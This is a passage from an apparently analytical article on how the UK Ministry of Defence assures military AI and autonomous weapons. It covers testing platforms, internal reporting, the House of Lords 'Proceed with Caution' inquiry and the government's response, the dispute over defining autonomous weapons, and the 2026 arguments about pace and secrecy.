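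These rules matter more now that Britain can train military AI on battlefield data at Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs. Cole and Wilkinson report that in August 2026 it became the first foreign partner with access to the labs. The data could show how a real enemy hides, jams and deceives, which no British range can fully imitate. But it is hard to check, because British teams would have to establish who labelled the images and how well. A model trained on data from the Ukrainian front may also do worse in the Arctic or at sea.

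A partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy followed in September. Cole and Wilkinson describe anxiety in Westminster about a "kill switch" and growing dependence on an ally that some policymakers distrust. Dependence also affects assurance. The Ministry of Defence advises teams to check whether foreign export controls on data, algorithms or models would stop Britain from maintaining and modifying a system. If they would, British engineers might find a fault and have to wait for permission to fix it.

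### Where the evidence comes from

The two main introductions to assurance for project teams are Dstl's short "biscuit book" on assuring AI and autonomous systems, which the Ministry recommends as an overview, and the Defence AI Centre's *AI Practitioner's Handbook*, which follows a system through its life. In Whittaker's view, the handbook's structure reinforces the message that risks and obligations change over time and need continuous management. Both documents explain how to gather evidence, but project teams must gather it themselves.

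The AI Model Arena produces some of the evidence. The Defence AI Centre developed this testing platform with Advai, a British AI company, and a government investment fund, and it went live in March 2026, according to Hogan Lovells. According to the UK Government's *Launching the AI Model Arena*, from November 2025, it can assess up to 100 models at once for performance, reliability, robustness and security. It grew out of Royal Navy work in which the Ministry first ran independent side-by-side tests of models from several suppliers. Testing models this way is better than reading each company's account of its own tests.

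The Arena sorts promising models from weak ones, and fuller testing comes before deployment. The fuller testing matters partly because the top score among many entrants tends to overstate how accurate that model is. Suppose 100 companies enter models that all miss 5% of vehicles, and each model is tested on 200 pictures. If their mistakes are independent, there is about a 93% chance that at least one model will, by luck, miss four or fewer, an apparent miss rate of 2% or better. The remedy is to test the winning model again on new pictures and rely on the second score.

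The government also predicted that the approach would "ultimately deliver the same insight as more intensive review techniques", and much faster. This is hard to believe for weapons, because an automated test of a model can't show how that model works with a particular gun and a tired crew.

The Arena has come close to covering weapons. The Ministry of Defence's *DDAITF/008 Computer Vision Capability*, a notice of September 2026, invited companies to compete on detecting military objects for autonomous drones in an AI-enabled swarm. The Ministry did not say whether the drones would be armed, and unarmed scouting drones also need to detect tanks. The wider plan is more explicit. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a commentary from a London defence think tank, quotes the plan's promise to "deliver operational impact through AI-enabled swarms". It adds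 that people often talk about swarming with little understanding of what is possible today.

The first stage was due to run from 16 September to 11 October. The second, from 14 to 30 October, was due to use more representative data and involve closer work with military users. A third stage is due in early 2027. The first two stages' combined length of about six weeks is enough to compare suppliers, but testing only in autumn does not show how a model performs in snow or summer foliage. The Ministry described this phase as a baseline for experiments, which is fair given the short schedule.

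The Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce, which has £100 million and reports directly to the head of the armed forces, sponsors the competition. It measures success in "operational advantage delivered, not technology demonstrated", according to the UK Government's *Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (TF RAID)* page. The taskforce's exemptions from standard controls could matter because projects with a "major" ethical rating go through bodies such as the investment committee. The government has not explained whether the taskforce's projects still go through these bodies.

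### The senior officers and their first report

Each large organisation within the Ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who makes sure it has the right processes, training and routes for raising concerns. Each organisation must also send the second permanent secretary a yearly statement of AI ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence. The Ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (October 2025) summarises the first statements and lists 17 organisations with such an officer, including the Army, Navy, Air Force, UK Hydrographic Office, and Oil and Pipeline Agency.

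These officers do not develop, test or certify AI systems. Local managers handle most risks and pass the more significant ones upwards. So a statement that the Army governs AI well is not evidence that any Army weapon works. The reporting rules are also unclear, because JSP 936 requires project leaders to tell the officer about AI projects of "medium or high" risk, but neither word appears among the five ratings.

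The Ministry of Defence judged that its implementation of responsible AI was "at a formative stage". Over half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, while a minority reported that they were not yet using AI. The Ministry had not finished turning high-level policy into usable guidance for particular uses. The most significant problem across all the statements was a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced people.

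The Ministry also concluded that the level of governance matched the level of AI activity. This conclusion is harder to assess, because the organisations were reporting on themselves and the published summary contains few numbers. It doesn't say how many systems were rated severe, sent up for approval or stopped, and it names no weapon. The admissions about skills are more convincing than the praise, because a department has little reason to report a staff shortage that doesn't exist. The Ministry promised to act on "the report's recommendations", but the published version doesn't list them.

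A second set of statements should have followed in 2026. No successor to the report appeared to be public by early December, so outsiders can't tell whether the shortage has eased.

### Can the Ministry judge what it buys?

The shortage of skilled people weakens every approval described above, because a risk owner who can't interpret test results has to trust whoever wrote them. CSIS argues that procurement also needs specialist judgement to tell whether AI works as intended, and that recent reforms made buying faster without necessarily addressing what is unusual about AI. Its six recommendations aim to make the Ministry an "intelligent customer", fit contracts to the way AI works, and build a trusted market of suppliers and assurance providers.

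The Ministry of Defence had already conceded much of this. In its 2025 report, it warned of fragmented and duplicated work, particularly where organisations lack the maturity to act as intelligent customers, and said contract terms urgently needed to be more consistent. These weaknesses are probably real, since the department and its outside critics agree on them.

*Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026), a study from a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, also examines the market for assurance. Outside assessors could supply skills that the Ministry can't hire fast enough, and could compare similar systems across several organisations. But an assessor paid by the supplier has a reason to please the supplier, and one without security clearance can't see the most important data. The Ministry would also still need someone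 who understands the assessor's report well enough to reject a weapon because of it.

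## What did Parliament find, and how did the government answer?

In December 2023 a House of Lords committee published *Proceed with Caution*, probably the most thorough study Parliament has made of AI in British weapons. The committee warned that the Ministry of Defence offered AI specialists about half of what companies paid, and so could struggle to find people able to scrutinise its suppliers. Nearly two years later the Ministry itself reported a shortage of skilled people.

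The Lords set up the committee, chaired by Lord Lisvane, in January 2023 to consider the use of AI in weapon systems. It heard 35 witnesses and received nearly 70 written submissions, according to Drone Wars UK's *Proceed with caution* (2023). The campaign group, which had itself given evidence, noted that all the members came from the core of Britain's political and military establishment. They included Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, and Lord Houghton, a former head of the armed forces, so the committee's criticisms are hard to dismiss as hostility to the military.

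The members wanted Britain to use AI in weapons. But in *Aspiration vs reality* (2023), UK Parliament's summary of the findings, they said the government had not lived up to its promise to be "ambitious, safe, responsible". They also said they had not yet found the transparency that the Ministry described as central to its approach.

The government replied in February 2024 in *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (Ministry of Defence, 2024). The committee had made 36 numbered conclusions and recommendations, and the table gives the main ones.

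| What the committee wanted | Reply | Reason or detail given |
|---|---|---|
| Standards for testing autonomous weapons | Accepted in part | Existing processes worked, and the Ministry would update them as it learned more |
| Continuous audit of datasets, and independent certification where appropriate | Partly under way | Work on data quality and sharing had begun, but the Ministry did not promise independent certification |
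| Thresholds for repeating a legal review | Accepted in part | "Material changes" would call for a new review, but the Ministry set no threshold |
| Definitions of fully and partially autonomous weapons | Declined | Campaigners and adversaries could use a definition to press for a ban |
| Meaningful human control in every AI-enabled autonomous weapon | Accepted | Existing policy already committed the Ministry to it |
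| An independent committee to overhaul AI procurement | Left open | Reform had begun, and the Ministry would consider outside expertise |
| British leadership towards a ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications | Not accepted | The Ministry repeated its promise of human political control |
| A swift international agreement on lethal autonomous weapons | Declined | Existing humanitarian law was enough |
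| Time and information for Parliament to scrutinise AI policy | Accepted in principle | Secret material would reach Parliament through "appropriate mechanisms" |
| Yearly figures for spending on AI in defence | Not accepted for the time being | AI costs are hard to separate from those of larger programmes |

### Testing, data and legal review

The committee concluded that testing an autonomous weapon against every situation it might meet "may be impossible", but insisted that only weapons reliable and predictable enough for their context should be put into use. It asked for standards covering the quality and quantity of data, how people and machines work together, and the weapon's transparency and resilience. One witness, in a transcript published by UK Parliament, had stressed effective testing and "demonstrable reliability" because it is so hard to see how AI works.

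The Ministry agreed that testing must be rigorous, but called its existing processes "robust and effective". It promised to review its testing rules as its understanding of AI matured, and to consider whole teams of people and machines as well as the software. It also accepted that a model retrained for a new setting may need testing again. The main product of this work was JSP 936, a directive that the Ministry expected to publish in early 2024 but published that November. It covers most of the subjects on the committee's list, but lets each team set the required level of performance, so there is no common standard that weapons must meet.

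The committee also wanted the Ministry to compare autonomous weapons with human-operated ones, including the mistakes humans make. The Ministry replied that it would explore where AI outperforms people, but that its priority was to get the best from people and AI working together. It would also look at workload and training. A direct comparison with people would help check the Ministry's own argument that refusing to use AI can lead to deaths.

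The committee noted that real-world examples for training autonomous weapons are scarce, and that a supplier might not let anyone inspect the data used to train its model. The Ministry said it would "examine options" for contracts that require suppliers to disclose the model, the data and the training method. JSP 936 later advised teams to consider such access but did not require it.

The committee asked the government to demonstrate to Parliament that its legal reviews work for weapons that keep learning after deployment, and to set thresholds for a fresh review. The Ministry answered that reviews were not simple "review and release" events, and that it would need to adapt them to systems whose behaviour evolves. But it did not define the material change that would require a fresh review, and JSP 936 did not settle the question either.

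### Human control

The Ministry conceded less on human control than its agreement suggests. It adopted the phrase "meaningful human control", which is missing from the 2022 policy, but said that this control still works through "context-appropriate human involvement". It counted qualified people as involved if they use their judgement at any point in a system's life to direct or limit what it does. This would include an engineer who restricts a drone's search area months before a battle.

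The committee had asked for particular attention to the selection and attack of targets, where such early decisions may be out of date. The Ministry replied, as it had in 2022, that the right amount of control depends on context.

The government was more forthcoming about operators. It agreed that they need training before they use an autonomous weapon, but reasonably added that they don't need an engineer's knowledge of it. It was also exploring licences for military AI operators, with regular re-certification. Including software mistakes in the licence exam could make it easier to test whether operators notice them.

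### Should Britain define autonomous weapons?

The government most firmly rejected the committee's proposal to define autonomous weapons. The committee would have called a weapon "fully" autonomous if, once activated, it could identify, select and attack targets with lethal force without further human intervention, and "partially" autonomous if it had some decision-making autonomy in those functions. The committee argued that Britain couldn't make meaningful policy or take a full part in international talks without a definition. Other states had used flexible definitions that don't depend on a particular technology.

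Several peers developed the argument in a debate on 19 April 2024 (Hansard, 2024). Lord Browne compared the Ministry's position to making a suit for a man whose measurements are secret. He cited evidence from Mariarosaria Taddeo, a member of the Ministry's ethics panel, that vagueness lets unscrupulous states develop autonomous weapons without calling them that. Lord Clement-Jones, who had first suggested the inquiry, made a similar point about Britain, saying that the lack of a definition allows the government to assert that it has no fully autonomous weapons. Lady Anderson, speaking for Labour, then in opposition, said that ambiguity made it harder to talk to allies and industry. She suggested an agreed framework if a definition was unacceptable.

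The Ministry had first told the committee that a narrow definition would soon go out of date. By February 2024 it put more weight on the diplomatic risks. It said that many participants in the international debate treat any official definition as the first step towards a treaty banning whatever fits it, and that hostile states could then use the treaty to restrain Britain while ignoring it themselves. The Ministry also objected that the committee's wording described what a weapon could do but not the controls on it, so a ban could cover a weapon that its users never allow to act autonomously.

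This last objection has some merit. Lord Hamilton, a member of the committee, told the debate that the Navy's Phalanx gun can identify incoming threats and open fire by itself. Phalanx would probably count as fully autonomous under the committee's own definition, yet he said that even the campaigners against "killer robots" who gave evidence did not want to ban it. The Ministry's claim that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons also depends on excluding Phalanx, but the Ministry has declined to say where the boundary lies.

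The diplomatic argument also doesn't rule out a working definition for domestic use. The Ministry could, for instance, require an independent repeat of the tests for any weapon able to attack without further human approval. This would provide more evidence without addressing whether such weapons should be banned. Earl Attlee, who supported the Ministry, worried that definitions exclude developments nobody foresaw, but Lord Browne had already accepted that a provisional definition could change with the technology.

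### "Two cheers so far"

Lord Lisvane gave the government's reply "two cheers". He welcomed the commitments on human control, operators, data ownership and recruitment, and the review of the ethics panel's role. He complained, among other things, that the reply gave no detail on how the Ministry would create the testing standards. He also said that the government accepted the principle of accountability to Parliament but seemed to make no effort to show how it would work. Lord Mitchell, another member, called the reply "tepid and, on occasion, wrong".

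The government's answer on nuclear weapons was also disappointing. The Ministry has promised that humans will make the decision to use them, but this does not rule out AI in the systems that warn of an attack. Lord Lisvane acknowledged that machine learning could improve those systems, but he feared that officials with only minutes to decide might mistake a statistical correlation for a fact.

Lord Houghton, by contrast, asked the minister not to let undue caution hold back progress, and Lord Stevens thought Parliament should tolerate more risk in trials. Earl Attlee gave an example of what a test can miss. He imagined a drone that finds a battalion's armoured vehicles parked in the open, with the crews sitting around campfires a few hundred metres away. An officer who had read that enemy morale was collapsing would see that the unit had given up. Software with a perfect score for recognising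 vehicles might still recommend an unlawful attack.

Attlee argued that in a war of survival, an army will let its drones choose their own targets if the enemy jams their link to operators. If he is right, testers should find out how a drone behaves after it loses contact with its operator, even if official policy says that a drone will always have an operator.

The defence minister, Lord Minto, called the committee's recommendations on testing "eminently sensible", then repeated that effective processes already existed and that the Ministry would update them as necessary. He didn't change the government's position on the definition, and said that a quick international agreement on autonomous weapons would be "a gift to our adversaries". The Ministry had just published the minutes of the ethics panel's first six meetings, as the committee had asked.

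### The Commons committee asks for speed

The next parliamentary report, the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (January 2025), pressed for faster adoption. It did not cover safety, reliability or accountability, to avoid duplicating the Lords' work. But the Lords committee had reported almost a year before JSP 936 came out, so neither committee examined whether the directive's testing rules were adequate.

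The MPs noted that JSP 936 gave detailed guidance on managing risk but little on pace. They found a "say-do gap" between the Ministry's speeches about AI and its purchases. They wanted the Ministry to become more comfortable with experiments, and to buy simple versions of a system early and improve them in use. Edward Stringer, a retired air marshal, told the inquiry that "the battlefield is the battle lab" and that a drone may last only a few weeks in battle before the enemy learns to defeat it.

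Five of the eleven people who gave oral evidence worked for companies, including Palantir and Anduril, that sell to armed forces and gain from faster buying. Stringer's point is still serious for testers. If a weapon needs new software every few weeks, a three-month test programme will always be assessing a version the enemy has already beaten, and commanders will be tempted to skip it. Testers must then work faster or accept weaker evidence. James Black of the research institute RAND Europe told the MPs that defence also has good reasons, including safety, to be more cautious than software companies.

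On contracts, the Lords wanted the Ministry to set objectives in advance, with clear criteria, and to keep checking them after deployment through regular independent audits. The MPs thought that the Ministry specified too much too early, which stopped suppliers from finding better solutions. One witness suggested contracting for outcomes instead. A contract could satisfy both committees by fixing the result and the test but leaving the design to the supplier. For example, the Ministry could require a system to detect 99 in 100 drones in fog without dictating whether it uses a camera or radar.

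The MPs also found weaknesses relevant to testing. The Ministry had missed its target to provide cloud computing for secret data by the end of 2022. Developers who lack secure computing will struggle to test models on classified footage. The trade body techUK was unsure whether the Defence AI Centre could make the armed services follow a particular approach. An officer of one-star rank, the most junior of the general ranks, ran the centre, and the MPs wanted the head of the armed forces to lead the change instead.

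The House of Commons Defence Committee published the government's response in April 2025 as its *3rd Special Report* (2025). That September, an informal group of MPs and peers interested in AI took evidence on AI-enabled weapons from serving officers, according to Big Innovation Centre's *AI in Military and Defence* (2026). Unlike a select committee, such a group can't oblige the government to reply to its findings.

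### The argument over pace and openness in 2026

Spending has since grown. In the 2024 debate, Lord Minto said that just over £54 million had been spent on AI research in the previous financial year. The 2026 Defence Investment Plan gives autonomous systems an average of more than £1.25 billion a year. The second figure presumably includes aircraft, boats and vehicles as well as software, so the two are not directly comparable, but they show how far the Ministry has moved from research towards buying equipment.

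The new prime minister, Andy Burnham, reached the agreements with Ukraine and the United States within a month of each other. Britain will support Ukraine with research and development in return for its battlefield data. The American agreement is meant to help British and American forces work together and to protect critical infrastructure.

Cole and Wilkinson accept that AI speeds up military decisions and that cheap, precise systems help small forces compete with larger ones. But they argue that rapid investment without safeguards could undermine the security it is meant to provide. Their example is the American strike on an Iranian school, which a United Nations fact-finding mission had reasonable grounds to believe was a potential war crime.

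Their call for mandatory testing goes further than JSP 936. That directive already says that teams "must" test, but the Ministry wrote it and allows its own teams to depart from it. A legal duty to test, or an outside body with the power to stop a weapon, would be harder to bypass under pressure. Either would also be slower, and nobody has shown that an outside body could find the expert staff that the Ministry lacks.

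Campaigners put more emphasis on secrecy. Overton (2026), in *Britain's military AI revolution*, an article for the charity Action on Armed Violence, argued that secrecy, reliance on private contractors and weak safeguards raise concerns about human control. Drone Wars UK, in *Proceed in Harmony* (2024), accused the government of "puffing up" its recent work on military AI and of welcoming the Lords' advice where it suited the Ministry's own agenda, but found the government's acceptance of rigorous testing encouraging.

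In its 2024 reply, the Ministry of Defence argued for speed because threats were growing, potential adversaries had not promised to keep humans in control, and Britain needed the "freedom of action" to develop lawful defences. It said that security limits how far it can consult outsiders, and that it does not usually consult the general public on defence. It also claimed that the UK was a leading nation in transparency about military AI. That claim is fairer for policy than for test results, because few results for actual weapons are public.

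Secrecy about those results is often justified. For example, an enemy who learned that a British drone misses one vehicle in eleven in fog would attack in fog. But the Ministry could publish how many weapons failed their tests last year, and how many entered service without meeting every requirement, without exposing a particular weakness. In the 2024 debate, Lord Hamilton praised airlines for sharing what they learn from accidents across their industry. Allied forces could likewise privately share what they learn from failed tests.

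Parliament can also examine secret information in private. The Ministry gave the Lords committee closed briefings during its inquiry, and the committee warned that secrecy "must not be used to sidestep accountability". But the Lords had appointed that committee for a single inquiry. Lord Mitchell, who had pushed for a formal mechanism to keep its findings up to date, asked the minister, Lord Minto, to suggest one, but Lord Minto did not do so in his speech.
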